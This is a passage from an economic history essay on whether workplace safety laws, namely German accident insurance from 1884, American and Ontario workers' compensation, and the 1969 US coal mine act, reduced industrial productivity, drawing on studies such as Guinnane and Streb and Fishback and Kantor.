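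A firm's contribution units are its wage bill multiplied by the risk figure. If a firm has 100 of an association's 1,000 units and the association spends 50,000 marks in a year, the firm pays a tenth of that, 5,000 marks, whether its own workers had no accidents or twenty.

Suppose a guard costing 300 marks would prevent an accident that costs the association 1,000 marks. The guard is worth buying for the members as a whole, but the firm would save only 100 marks on its premium, so fitting it would lose the firm 200 marks.

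Until 1896, associations calculated risk figures by giving a death a weight of 10, a permanent total disability 30, a permanent partial disability 15 and a temporary injury 1. These weights measured the expense to the association rather than the harm to the worker. A death counted for a third as much as a permanent total disability because a widow's pension cost less than a disabled worker's.

The risk classes were also crude. In 1897 the smelting and rolling-mill association of the Rhineland and Westphalia gave gun-drillers and non-iron smelters the same risk figure, 35. Its accident records implied 56 for the gun-drillers and 25 for the smelters. The smelters were therefore subsidising a trade more than twice as dangerous as their own.

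Politics within an association could also distort the risk figures. Large firms had more votes, and members sometimes overcharged an unpopular minority. The south-west German iron association proposed a figure of 23 for firms that operated steam rollers, although their accidents implied about 15. The firms appealed to the Imperial Insurance Office, which supervised the associations, and got the figure lowered to 16.

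The Office caused a different problem by requiring associations to use all their accident records since the scheme began. In iron and steel, serious non-fatal accidents fell from 5.8 per thousand workers before 1909 to 4.7 in 1910, a drop of 19 per cent. Averaging one year at the new rate with twenty-four at the old rate would have lowered the recorded risk by less than 1 per cent. The engineering association had defied this requirement in 1896, when it based its figures on only three years of accidents because its new safety rules had made the older records misleading.

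### Liability as a tax on labour

Guinnane and Streb use a simple model to compare these premiums with full liability. A firm employs *l* workers at wage *w* and uses capital *k* at interest rate *r*. It sells its output, *f*(*l*, *k*), at price *p*. Accidents cost *g* marks per worker. Safety measures can reduce this by *e* marks, but cost the firm *v*(*e*) marks per worker, and each further reduction costs more than the last. If the firm must pay for all its own accidents:

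profit = *p* × *f*(*l*, *k*) − *wl* − *rk* − (*g* − *e*)*l* − *v*(*e*)*l*

The last two terms grow with the number of workers, so they act as a tax on labour. Each worker costs *w* + (*g* − *e*) + *v*(*e*) instead of *w*, so the firm uses more machinery and fewer workers to produce the same output.

The firm also has a reason to prevent accidents. It spends on safety until one more mark saves only one mark of accident costs. At that point *v*′(*e*), the cost of the last unit of safety, equals 1.

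If *n* firms of equal size share their accident costs equally, a firm that prevents one mark of accidents saves only 1/*n* of a mark. It therefore stops spending on safety sooner, where *v*′(*e*) = 1/*n*. If the risk figure for the firm's class never changes with its accidents, the firm saves nothing and spends nothing on safety.

The next table gives an invented example in which all firms are alike. Accidents cost 30 marks per worker if nobody prevents any, and reducing that by *e* marks costs *e*²/40 marks.

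| Who pays for accidents | Safety spending per worker | Remaining accident costs per worker | Employer's total cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | 0 | 30 marks | 0 |
| The employer responsible | 10 marks | 10 marks | 20 marks |
| Ten employers, shared equally | 0.10 marks | 28 marks | 28.10 marks |
| Employers, through a fixed risk class | 0 | 30 marks | 30 marks |

Sharing accident costs among employers leaves the average employer worse off than full liability would, because each firm neglects precautions that would have saved the group money. The premium still acts as a tax on labour, since a firm can reduce it by cutting its wage bill.

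Pooling also favours dangerous firms. If two firms of equal size have accident costs of 10 and 50 marks per worker and both pay 30, labour is 20 marks per worker too cheap for the dangerous firm and 20 marks too expensive for the safe one. Guinnane and Streb point out that this moves workers towards the more dangerous jobs.

For most of the period, premiums averaged about 1.6 per cent of wages, and the most expensive quarter of the associations charged about 2 per cent. Premiums of this size could have raised labour productivity slightly by encouraging firms to use more machinery. If firms increased machinery per worker in proportion to the added labour cost, by 1.6 per cent, and capital's share of costs was a third, output per worker would rise once by about 0.5 per cent, with no change in TFP. The effect would be smaller if workers accepted lower wages in return for insurance, or if the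 premiums partly replaced damages employers were already paying.

Insurance could also have changed how often people worked. Before 1884, German miners had mutual funds that paid them when they were sick or injured. Guinnane and Streb found in *Moral Hazard in a Mutual Health Insurance System* that sick pay tempted some miners to fake illness and that the funds never fully controlled this. Such absences lower output per worker employed but not output per hour worked.

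### Rules, inspectors and finer risk classes

The 1884 law let associations charge a firm more or less according to its own accident record, but few did so. The north-west iron and steel association explained in 1914 that many firms would apply for discounts, and that granting them would only cause discontent. Private insurers under the 1871 law had taken each firm's accident history into account, so the new system was worse in this respect.

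The Imperial Insurance Office therefore pressed for two changes. The first was more risk classes, so that each firm shared costs with fewer and more similar plants. The smelting and rolling-mill association refused the 26 classes the Office wanted in 1900, then refused a compromise of 13 and settled on seven. In 1910 it adopted 33. Across all associations, the average number of classes almost quadrupled between 1885 and 1914.

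The second change was stricter safety rules. In Weitzman's terms, the price of accidents was too low to make firms prevent enough of them, so the Office began ordering specific precautions. A circular of 1890 reported that belts and gears caused almost a quarter of serious machine accidents. Gears had injured workers in 731 cases, and most of those gears had no cover. The Office recommended covers and railings, and a rule against changing a belt while the machine ran at full speed. Lancashire's mill owners had fought over the same kind of hazard more than thirty years earlier.

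The associations' spending on rules and inspection nearly doubled as a share of premiums between 1900 and 1914, but fines remained tiny. In 1913 firms paid about 51 marks in fines for every million marks of wages, compared with roughly 16,000 marks in premiums, so fines can't have been a burden on industry. Income from fines had declined slightly over the years, which could mean that more firms obeyed or that inspectors preferred persuasion.

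### Did accidents fall?

The total accident rate rose after the scheme began and declined from 1907, but at 9.7 per thousand workers in 1914 it was still more than double its initial level. Most of the increase was in minor accidents. Serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half from the mid-1890s to 1914. The death rate declined too, but only by about 0.1 per thousand workers over the whole period.

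Minor accidents are the least reliable part of the record, because a worker might ignore a bruise or take the rest of the day off without anyone filing a report. Some of the increase in minor accidents could reflect greater safety, if a machine guard meant a cut finger instead of a crushed hand. Guinnane and Streb found that a 10 per cent fall in serious accidents went with a 4.5 per cent rise in minor ones. The growth of dangerous industries explains little of the trend, which barely changes when Guinnane and Streb hold each association's share of the workforce at its 1886 level.

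To test whether rules and risk classes reduced accidents, Guinnane and Streb first followed 68 associations from year to year. Associations that increased their spending on inspection had fewer deaths and serious accidents. The number of risk classes had no clear effect in the 49 associations for which they had that data.

This comparison could mislead if rising accidents led an association to hire more inspectors. The second test therefore used each association's past claims and membership to predict its policies, then estimated how accidents varied with the predicted policies. This gave larger estimates than the first comparison.

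| Change in policy | Fatal accidents | Serious non-fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more risk classes | −7.9% | −12.2% |
| 10 per cent more spending on enforcement | −1.5% | −1.8% |

The estimates for enforcement are more trustworthy than those for risk classes, because both tests support them. Guinnane and Streb warn that past claims and membership probably predict the number of risk classes poorly, which makes the risk-class estimates unreliable. They also caution against applying these estimates to large changes. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a fourfold increase in risk classes would have cut deaths by two-thirds and serious accidents by four-fifths, far more than they actually fell.

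*Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2015), the published version of the study, also concludes that earlier and more consistent use of the rules and incentives would have reduced accidents sooner, but it judges the scheme a little less harshly. The 2012 paper describes a failure to stem the growth of accidents, while the 2015 version states that the scheme "initially failed" and attributes this to an initial unwillingness to use the tools in the law.

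### German productivity under the insurance law

German manufacturing grew more productive while employers paid these premiums. *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* (Broadberry and Burhop, 2007) estimates output per worker in both countries from national income data. The last two columns of the table show German output per worker as a percentage of British output per worker. The first of these adjusts for differences in the prices of manufactured goods, and the second converts at the market exchange rate.

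| Period | Germany (marks) | Britain (£) | German level, adjusted for prices | German level, at the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1875–84 | 1,428 | 69.3 | 92.4 | 101.0 |
| 1885–94 | 1,484 | 72.9 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| 1895–1904 | 1,679 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 97.3 |
| 1905–13 | 2,159 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 110.1 |

German output per worker rose by 51 per cent between the first period and the last, or about 1.4 per cent a year, and British output per worker rose by 39 per cent. Output is measured in money, so these figures include changes in prices as well as in the quantity of goods.

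Germany lost ground to Britain in the first two decades of the scheme, but more than made it up after 1904, while premiums continued and the associations were tightening their rules. The law may have contributed to the early decline, but the recovery makes it hard to argue that it permanently slowed growth. If the law had slowed German growth by half a percentage point a year for twenty-five years, output per worker would have ended up about 12 per cent lower than otherwise. Other German advantages would then have had to raise it by about 20 per cent relative to Britain's to produce the price-adjusted figures.

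Such advantages are possible, so the recovery doesn't prove that the law was harmless. German firms were adopting electricity and new machinery, which the smelting and rolling-mill association thought had also made work safer. These changes could have raised productivity and reduced serious accidents regardless of the insurance law. Britain is a poor guide to how Germany would have done without safety laws, because it had strict factory laws of its own. The 1884 law covered German mines, factories and steelworks all at once, which left no similar uninsured firms to compare them with. New limits on working hours also affected the same factories from 1891.

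The data are also too coarse to reveal a small loss. If premiums of 1.6 per cent of wages had reduced output by their full value, and wages were two-thirds of the value that manufacturers added to their materials, the loss would be about 1 per cent. Yet the two ways of converting marks into pounds produce German levels that differ by about 9 to 14 percentage points. Economic historians also disagree about the underlying output figures. Ritschl (2008), in *The Anglo-German productivity puzzle, 1895-1935*, notes that Broadberry and Burhop's separate estimates for 1907 and 1935 agree only if one accepts a disputed index of German industrial production.

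Comparing industries offers another check, because the associations with the most accidents charged the highest premiums. The next table shows the associations' accident rates beside Broadberry and Burhop's comparison of output per worker around 1907. The industrial categories in the two sources match only roughly.

| Industry | Accidents per thousand German workers, 1914 | German output per worker, Britain = 100 |
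|---|---|---|
| Mining | 10.2 | 79 |
| Metals and engineering | 9.9 (iron and steel) | 139 |
| Chemicals | 7.2 | 114 |
| Textiles and clothing | 2.5 (textiles) | 82 |

German metalworking was strong and textiles weak, the opposite of what we would expect if premiums had done serious damage. Mining fits that expectation better, but the two countries' coal seams differed too much for premiums to be the obvious explanation. The table is only weak evidence for the law, since Germany might have had an even larger lead in metals without it.

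The premiums were mostly transfers from employers to injured workers and their families, so they used up little labour or equipment. Guards, slower belt changes and time spent with inspectors used up more, but nobody seems to have recorded how much in German firms. The safety rules probably reduced serious accidents more than the premiums did, but their effect on productivity is harder to measure.

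## Workers' compensation in Britain and the United States

German insurance associations pooled accident costs, so a firm saved little by preventing an accident. The compensation laws that American states began to pass in 1911 came closer to charging each firm for its own accidents. These laws are therefore a better test of the third premise, that the gains from a safety law are smaller than its cost.

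### From negligence to compensation

Under English common law, which most American states and Ontario also followed, an injured worker had to prove that his employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer had three defences. Under assumption of risk, the law treated a worker who took a job with obvious dangers as having accepted them. The fellow-servant rule excused the employer if another employee had caused the injury. Contributory negligence excused him if the worker had been careless too. A mill hand who lost a finger after a foreman told him to clean a moving machine could fail on all three counts because he knew the machine was dangerous, the foreman was a fellow employee, and he should have kept his hand clear.

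Britain's Employers' Liability Act of 1880 narrowed the fellow-servant rule. A manual worker could now claim for injuries caused by defective machinery or by the negligence of a superior whose orders he had to obey. But he still had to prove negligence, and the Act capped damages at three years' earnings. In 1882 the courts ruled that employers could have workers sign these rights away.

The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made fault largely irrelevant to compensation for injuries in railways, factories, mines, quarries and some building work. An injured worker received half his earnings, up to £1 a week, from the third week of incapacity. If the injury was fatal, the worker's dependants received three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. Unlike Germany, Britain didn't force employers to insure, and workers could still sue for negligence instead.

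Each British Act took effect across the whole country at once, which makes its effects hard to isolate. American states adopted their laws at different times, forty-three of them between 1911 and 1921 (Fishback and Kantor, 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). Before these laws, the family of a worker killed on the job received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many families that got nothing. New Jersey's 1911 law gave a widow with two children 45 per cent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, worth about two and a half years' earnings.

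Total payments for injuries rose as well. Wisconsin employers paid injured workers about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906, and 82 cents in 1913 under the new law. At the Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia, the figure rose from 97 cents to $1.70.

### Why employers supported the laws

The Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* reports that court awards to injured workers became larger and more frequent because juries grew more sympathetic and states weakened employers' common-law defences. Many firms bought liability insurance, but its price varied widely. A firm in Ohio paid 1.8 times as much as a similar firm in Illinois. Workers' compensation replaced an uncertain cost with a predictable one, and Kantor and Fishback found that the severity of this liability crisis helped determine whether a state adopted a compensation law.

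Some large companies, including US Steel and International Harvester, already ran their own compensation plans and also supported a law because it would cover smaller companies that couldn't afford such plans. This would have raised their smaller rivals' costs, as Marvel thought the 1833 Act did to small British mills. Unions had long opposed compensation because their members would lose the right to sue, and because they wanted to prevent accidents rather than have employers pay for them. The American Federation of Labor dropped its opposition around 1909.

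Employers might also have expected to recover the cost by paying lower wages. In January 1911 an employer in Washington State predicted that this would happen with a proposed two-cent contribution to a first-aid fund, because Washington firms had to compete with those in Oregon and California. But Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, a review of Fishback and Kantor's book, questions whether employers or unions could have known how far wages would fall. The desire to escape lawsuits is a simpler explanation for employers' support.

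### How much workers paid

Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years in coal mining, lumber and the unionised building trades, allowing for product prices, skill and nationwide changes in pay. After a compensation law took effect, hourly earnings were 2.2 per cent lower in coal and 1.6 per cent lower in lumber. In the building trades the difference was 0.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

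They also estimated the wage offset, which is how much wages fell for each extra dollar of expected benefits (benefits weighted by the odds of each kind of injury). A dollar of expected benefits cost the employer about $1.67 in insurance, because the insurer had to cover its own expenses. At an offset of 1, workers therefore paid for their expected benefits through lower wages, and at 1.67 they paid the employer's full insurance cost. The table applies the estimates to a law that raises expected benefits by $10 per worker a year, which costs the employer $16.70.

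| Workers | Wage offset | Fall in annual wages | Employer's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, all districts | 1.72 | $17.20 | −$0.50 |
| Coal, no union members | 2.68 | $26.80 | −$10.10 |
| Coal, fully unionised | 0.44 | $4.40 | $12.30 |
| Lumber | 1.04 | $10.40 | $6.30 |
| Unionised building trades | About 0 | About 0 | About $16.70 |

The estimate for non-union miners is probably too high, since it implies that their employers profited from the law. The gap between union and non-union miners is also uncertain. A second version of the regression reverses the order, with offsets of 2.29 for non-union miners and 2.80 for union miners, although the difference isn't statistically significant. Fishback and Kantor suspect that membership figures misstated the union's strength during and after the First World War, when the government made many coal firms negotiate with it. In data from before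 1916, the union offset is smaller in both versions. Union workers may also have given up something other than wages, such as hours or working conditions.

Where wages fell by the full cost of insurance, labour became no more expensive, so firms had no new reason to employ fewer people or raise prices. Where unions kept wages up, the law acted as a small tax on labour. In Wisconsin, payments to injured workers rose by 58 cents per $100 of wages, or roughly 96 cents including insurers' expenses. In a factory where labour made up a quarter of costs, total costs would have risen by about 0.24 per cent if wages hadn't fallen.

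The effect on productivity would have been even smaller, because these payments, like the German premiums, were mostly transfers. The new system needed insurance clerks and inspectors, but they partly replaced lawyers. Fishback and Kantor estimate that lawyers took 13 to 23 per cent of what injured workers received under the old system, and probably less than 5 per cent under the new one.

Employers still have a reason to prevent accidents even when wages fall to offset the benefits promised by law. Wages fall throughout the trade, but a firm with fewer accidents than its rivals can still get a lower premium. This requires experience rating, or basing premiums on past accidents, which insurers at the time did fairly well for whole industries but less accurately for single firms.

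### Fewer deaths at machines, more deaths in mines

Compensation gives employers more reason to prevent accidents. It gives workers slightly less, because an injury costs them less, an effect economists call moral hazard. Which effect is larger depends on whether employers or workers can prevent the accident more cheaply.

In factories, the employer's incentive seems to have been stronger. The economist James Chelius (1976), whose work Fishback and Kantor summarise, studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in twenty-six states from 1900 to 1940. After he allowed for each state's safety regulations, both compensation and the earlier employers' liability laws were associated with fewer deaths. His death rate was crude because he divided deaths by the whole labour force rather than by hours spent near machines. Buffum (1992) reanalysed the same records and, in some versions of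 the test, found a smaller effect of compensation that could have been due to chance. Buffum also found that a federal law weakening two of the employers' defences reduced accidents on interstate railways.

In coal mines, liability and compensation laws were associated with higher death rates. Fishback (1987) studied the twenty-three leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days worked. Death rates were 17 per cent higher under employers' liability laws. Under compensation laws, they were 20 to 23 per cent higher in states that ran an insurance fund, but there was no clear effect in states without one. His 1992 estimates were 20 per cent for liability laws and 28 per cent for compensation laws. Buffum, using a separately built sample, estimated 25 per cent for liability laws and 19 per cent for compensation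 laws.

Better reporting might explain some of this increase, though a death in a mine is hard to hide. Fishback and Kantor argue that miners took more risks. A miner paid by the ton could stop to set a roof prop or finish loading his car first. If he finished the car and the roof fell on him, he would probably get nothing under the old law because he had been careless. Under compensation he would get a benefit, so he had slightly less to lose by finishing the car. Few roof falls killed anyone, and miners presumably did not expect to die in one.

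Working faster can't account for the whole rise in deaths. By the estimate from 500 American mines described earlier, miners would have had to work more than 50 per cent faster to raise deaths by 28 per cent. They more plausibly skipped particular precautions, such as setting props. To the extent that miners produced more by taking these risks, compensation raised both measured productivity and deaths.

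Mine owners could have prevented more roof falls only by hiring many more supervisors. A mine foreman might walk all day to visit sixty men in their separate rooms, and the roof could change after he left. A factory foreman could see sixty men in about two hours, or watch the whole floor from a catwalk. Suppose one more visit a day to each of 600 workers would save $3,000 a year in compensation, and a foreman costs $1,000 a year. The mine needs ten more foremen, at $10,000, so paying the claims is cheaper. A factory working a ten-hour day needs only two more, at $2,000, so it saves money by preventing the accidents.

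The factory owner could also bolt a permanent guard over a gear, whereas miners had to secure new sections of roof as they dug further into the coal.

### The company safety movement

According to Silvestre's *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939*, the historian Mark Aldrich has shown that compensation often led employers to set up new organisations to prevent accidents. In the United States, large companies mostly did this work internally. US Steel had begun before the state laws. Its safety committee adopted 90 per cent of the 6,000 suggestions it received, and the company covered gears it had left open. The Department of Labor reports that accident rates fell within a few years by 43 per cent at US Steel, 55 per cent at Inland Steel and 71 per cent at Jones and Laughlin. *Safety and Production*, the American Engineering Council's 1928 study, puts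 the fall at US Steel at 86 per cent over thirteen years.

These companies chose to publicise their results, and national figures can't show how typical those results were. Although DeBlois ran the safety engineering division of an insurers' bureau, he concluded in *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913?* that American accident statistics were too poor to answer that question.

It is also unclear how much of the movement came from the price compensation put on accidents. The Department of Labor thinks premiums were so low that a discount for a good safety record would have mattered little. In New Jersey, insurance for an average manufacturing worker would have cost about 2 per cent of his earnings, so a 10 per cent discount would have saved the firm 20 cents per $100 of wages. But insurers also sent inspectors who showed employers how to remove hazards, and steel and machinery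 firms redoubled their safety programmes after the laws passed. Compensation may have worked as much by bringing expert advice into factories as by changing what accidents cost.

### Ontario tries inspection, then compensation

Ontario tried the two approaches in turn. Its Factories Act of 1884 set standards for machine guards, elevators, ventilation and fire safety. The province appointed few inspectors and told them to be reasonable and avoid confrontation. Most employers easily resisted them. The rate of fatal accidents in manufacturing held steady until about 1900, then rose as annual growth in output per worker increased from 0.3 to 4.7 per cent.

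Under a compensation Act of 1914, employers paid into a provincial fund, and a plant that neglected safety risked a higher rate. Contributions averaged 1.18 per cent of payroll from 1915 to 1939, somewhat less than German premiums before the war. The law also let employers form safety associations, which wrote rules for their own industries and hired inspectors. The main federation had only twelve inspectors in the 1920s, but in some years its associations reported visiting almost every plant.

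Fatal accidents fell from 1918 onward, even between 1922 and 1929, when manufacturing grew by 6.6 per cent a year, so a slump can't explain the whole decline. Silvestre judges that changes in the mix of industries, working hours, electrification and medicine don't fully account for it either. But temporary injuries didn't decline until the Depression.

Ontario's experience is often better evidence for enforcing rules than for replacing them with financial incentives. The province's first safety standards had few inspectors and little coercion behind them, and they failed. Later standards covered many of the same hazards, including unfenced machinery, but employers had a financial reason to admit inspectors. The effect of the contributions can't be separated from that of the associations' rules, because there is only one province and no comparison group. The same combination of insurance and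 employer-run inspection had reduced serious accidents in Germany.

Ontario's employers thought they also gained from safety through less absenteeism, lower staff turnover and fewer disputes. But they had paid for the system and had reason to call it a good investment, so output figures would be better evidence than their opinion.

### Was the safe factory the efficient factory?

The American Engineering Council tried to collect such figures for the 1928 study. Insurers had proposed the research, hoping to prevent losses as well as settle claims. Companies supplied their records in confidence, and the Council sorted them into industrial groups that together employed about a million people. For each group it compared changes in output per hour worked with changes in the frequency and severity of accidents. The Council would have preferred to measure efficiency, meaning output relative to all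 inputs, but knew no way to add up labour, power and materials.

In groups with rising accident rates, employees who worked where output per hour was rising outnumbered those who worked where it was falling by ten to one. In groups with falling accident rates, the ratio was 109 to one. *Safety and Production* therefore describes a safe factory as eleven times as likely to be productive as an unsafe one, and reports a correlation of 0.835. It also mistakenly equates a perfect correlation with causation, although two things can move together perfectly because a third drives both.

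The figure of eleven depends heavily on the Council's decision to count as safe some groups where accidents had become less severe but somewhat more frequent. The published ratios imply that these groups had about 330,000 employees, compared with 513,083 in the groups where both frequency and severity fell. Without the mixed groups, the safe factories would be about seven times likelier to be productive. If the Council had classed them as unsafe because their accidents were more frequent, the figure would have been only about 1.2. Groups with falling output employed only about 15,000 people, so reclassifying even one of them could also change the result considerably.

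The study also followed 330 plants from year to year. Output rose and accident frequency fell together in 47.3 per cent of the yearly changes. If output rose in 70 per cent of years and accidents fell in two-thirds of all years, the two would coincide about as often even if they were unrelated. The committee was encouraged by 81 plants where the share was 60.9 per cent, but it had chosen those plants because they showed this pattern.

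Many industries became more productive and more dangerous at the same time. *Findings of the Committee*, a chapter of the study, lists ten such groups with 72,200 employees. At four automobile companies, output per hour rose by 19.5 per cent, accident frequency by 4.4 per cent and severity by 22.2 per cent. The Council believed that productivity and danger were both rising across American industry in the 1920s. Accidents per hour had recently risen, but output per hour had risen faster, so there were fewer injuries for each car or barrel of flour produced than before.

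Good management could explain why some firms did well on both safety and productivity. The Council thought so, noting that nearly all the firms in its best table were nationally known for progressive management, and it credited the same managers with both records. If so, forcing a badly run factory to buy guards would make it safer but not necessarily more productive.

The time saved by preventing accidents was too small to explain large gains in output. In one set of accidents that the Council examined, about nine uninjured workers stopped work after each accident and lost a total of about six hours. Fishback and Kantor's rough figures imply about 132 compensable accidents a year for every thousand factory workers. At that rate, the stoppages would have taken less than one hour per worker from a working year of perhaps 2,500 hours, so halving the accidents would have raised output per hour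 by less than 0.02 per cent. Avoiding damage to machines and the training of replacements would add to the gain, but even a gain ten times as large would be under 0.2 per cent.

The study is more useful as evidence against a large loss of productivity. Firms with hundreds of thousands of employees reduced their accidents while raising output per hour, so safety can't have seriously obstructed their production. It could still have slowed the growth in output per hour slightly. The Council had no way to tell how fast that growth would have been without the safety programmes.

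### American productivity in the 1920s

Productivity in American manufacturing grew exceptionally fast soon after most states had adopted workers' compensation. The economist John Kendrick estimated that the sector's total factor productivity grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, compared with well under 1 per cent in the previous decade. By the late 1920s, forty-three of the forty-eight states had compensation laws, according to Whitney's *Statement of the Problem*, the opening section of the Council's study.

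The laws are unlikely to have caused this acceleration. Factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors, and a machine with its own motor needed no overhead shaft or long belt, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Electrification also removed the shafts and belts that had killed workers in Lancashire, and Silvestre considers it a main contributor to safety. Some of the link between safe and productive factories in the 1928 study may therefore be due to new motors rather than good managers or safety programmes.

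The costs of compensation and safety work were small compared with this growth. Whitney put spending on the safety movement at "some millions of dollars" a year. Manufacturers' wage bill was about $11 billion, so even $50 million would have been less than 0.5 per cent of that. The earlier estimate for compensation in Wisconsin was 0.24 per cent of a factory's costs, assuming employers recovered nothing through lower wages. Productivity growth of 5 per cent a year would have made up for a 0.24 per cent loss in less than three weeks.

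## The US Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969

The Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 is the strongest historical case of a safety law that reduced productivity. The average American underground miner produced 5.8 tons of coal per shift in 1950 and 15.6 tons in 1969. Output per shift then fell every year until 1977, when it was 8.7 tons. The Act probably caused most of the fall up to 1973. Strikes, a new union contract and a surge in coal prices better explain the later decline. Productivity rose again from about 1978, with the Act still in force.

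### What the Act required

In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. According to MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, the disaster led to reform after years of deaths and growing awareness of black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. President Nixon signed the Act on 30 December 1969.

*The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson, 1976), a doctoral dissertation that is sceptical of nearly all safety regulation, describes the Act's terms in detail. Inspectors had to visit every underground mine four times a year. They had to order miners out of any area in imminent danger and any area where a violation could contribute to a hazard. The earlier law had given owners 90 days to correct such violations. Owners now also had to pay the idled miners for the rest of the shift, or for up to a week if the failure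 to comply was the owner's fault.

Every violation carried a fine of up to $10,000. Between 1970 and May 1974 the government assessed $44.4 million in fines but settled for about $7 million, less than a cent for each ton mined underground. Owners probably worried more about orders that stopped production.

### How the rules slowed the work

By 1975, continuous mining machines produced almost two-thirds of underground coal. They cut coal from the face with a large rotating bit and pass it straight back for haulage. The Act affected almost every stage of their crews' work.

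Before the shift, someone had to check the area for methane and other hazards. The crew hung a curtain to steer fresh air to the face, and had to extend it as the machine advanced. Wherever electrical equipment was running, someone tested for methane every twenty minutes, and everyone had to leave if the reading passed 1.5 per cent. Other workers followed the machine to bolt the roof, under a plan the owner had filed with the government. Between shifts, workers spread powdered rock near the face to keep coal dust from exploding.

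The owner also had to sample the air and keep breathable dust below 3 milligrams per cubic metre, and below 2 after three years. He couldn't meet these limits by handing out respirators, though Henderson thought that would have been cheaper.

Some of these tasks required extra workers who cut no coal. Others stopped the machine while the whole crew waited, and a stop loses more coal when the machine is fast. A ten-minute methane check loses 20 tons at a machine that cuts two tons a minute, but only 5 tons at one that cuts half a ton a minute. *Determinants of Coal Mine Labor Productivity Change* (Baker and Stevenson, 1979), a study for the US Departments of Energy and Labor, found that continuous mining was more productive than other underground methods in the 1960s but less productive after the Act. These stops may be why. Continuous mining was also dustier, so the new dust limits were harder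 to meet.

According to Baker and Stevenson, Richard Gordon and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tried to add up these effects for 326 mine sections. Gordon's team estimated that stoppages cut a section's output by 12 to 23 per cent, and assumed that the crew, including support workers, grew from 20 to 30.

If a section of 20 workers had produced 312 tons a shift, or 15.6 tons each, adding ten workers who cut no coal would lower the average to 10.4 tons. The stoppages would then lower it to between 8.0 and 9.2 tons, about the industry's level in 1977. In a thesis, Charles Fettig made the same assumption about crews and concluded that the Act had lowered productivity by 45 per cent.

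These estimates are probably too high, because they leave almost nothing for any other cause to explain. Most of the estimated loss comes from the assumed ten extra workers, and neither study measured how many of them the Act required.

### Underground and surface mines compared

Surface mines, where machines strip away the soil and rock above the coal, are a rough comparison group. The Act covered them too, but with half as many inspections and far fewer rules. The table uses Baker and Stevenson's national figures for tons per miner-shift.

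| Year | Underground mines | Surface mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 15.6 | 35.7 |
| 1973 | 11.7 | 36.3 |
| 1974 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| 1975 | 9.5 | 26.7 |
| 1976 | 9.1 | 26.4 |

Between 1969 and 1973, productivity fell by 25 per cent in underground mines and rose by 2 per cent in surface mines. Between 1973 and 1976, it fell by 22 per cent in underground mines and by 27 per cent in surface mines. The Act therefore looks like the main cause of the early decline underground, but not of the later one.

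The comparison is imperfect because surface mining was moving to the West, where thick seams near the surface raised the national average for surface mines. Within Appalachia, surface productivity fell by 5 per cent between 1970 and 1973, compared with 15 per cent for underground mines nationally. Surface mines also faced new state laws that made them restore the land, which would have lowered their productivity and made the Act's effect on underground productivity look smaller than it was.

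The closure of small mines could also hide some of the Act's harm to productivity. The number of underground mines fell from 3,450 in 1969 to 1,737 in 1973, and small mines tended to be less productive, so their closure raised average productivity. Henderson argues that the miners' union and the large unionised companies supported the law because it would eliminate small non-union competitors. Marvel makes a similar argument about large textile mills and Britain's 1833 factory law. But the number of mines had already been falling for years before the Act, and in Illinois, Baker and Stevenson found that the mines that closed after it were much like those that had closed before.

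### Strikes, helpers, recruits and high prices

The coal industry changed in several other ways during the 1970s. It had shrunk for two decades as customers switched to oil and gas, and the union and the owners had cooperated to keep it in business. They accepted mechanisation and, by some accounts, worked together to prevent safety legislation. They also avoided strikes, and the union authorised none between 1950 and 1970.

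National strikes followed in 1971, 1974 and 1977–78, along with many unauthorised "wildcat" strikes. The share of working time lost to stoppages rose from 1.1 per cent in the 1960s to 5.1 per cent between 1970 and 1976. Strikes disrupted work before and after they took place, partly because customers rushed to build up stocks beforehand and restock afterwards. They didn't directly lower output per shift, since striking miners worked no shifts.

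The union's 1974 contract required a full-time helper for every operator of a continuous mining machine and for every roof-bolter who worked alongside one. Baker and Stevenson cite an estimate that the contract reduced output by half a ton per shift.

Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. The underground workforce grew from 99,000 in 1969 to 146,000 in 1977, and the Act's black lung benefits encouraged older miners to retire. Yet Baker found in earlier work that a younger workforce was associated with slightly higher productivity. Illinois mines that expanded their workforce quickly were less productive, but this explained little of the overall decline.

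Coal prices rose from an average of $4.99 a ton in 1969 to $8.53 in 1973, then to $18.75 in 1975 after the oil embargo. High prices can lower productivity by letting inefficient mines open or stay open, but that doesn't seem to have been the main problem underground. At eleven Illinois mines that operated throughout 1966–1976, output per shift fell from 25.3 tons in 1969 to 12.9 in 1976. In Pike County, Kentucky, new underground mines were at least as productive as the average.

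Prices more plausibly affected what happened inside existing mines. An owner who could sell coal for $18 could afford to work a poor section, or to have miners open new areas that would produce little coal at first. He could also tolerate sloppy management that would have bankrupted him in 1965, which is an example of the X-inefficiency described earlier.

### How the studies divide the blame

Baker and Stevenson measured the Act's effect by the number of federal inspections per mine in each state. Using data from 1961 to 1975, they estimated that inspections lowered output per shift by 4.0 tons at their peak in 1973, equal to the entire fall in output per shift since 1969. Their estimate using only the years from 1970 implies a loss of 1.7 tons, or 1.4 tons when they included the previous year's coal price.

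Most of the difference comes from the choice of years. No mine was inspected under the Act in the 1960s, so the longer comparison counts anything else that lowered productivity in the 1970s as an effect of inspections. The shorter comparison misses any loss that affected all mines as soon as the Act began, regardless of how often they were inspected. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

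The next table breaks down the decline using the estimates that include coal prices.

| Cause | Change in tons per shift, 1970–73 | Change in tons per shift, 1973–75 |
|---|---|---|
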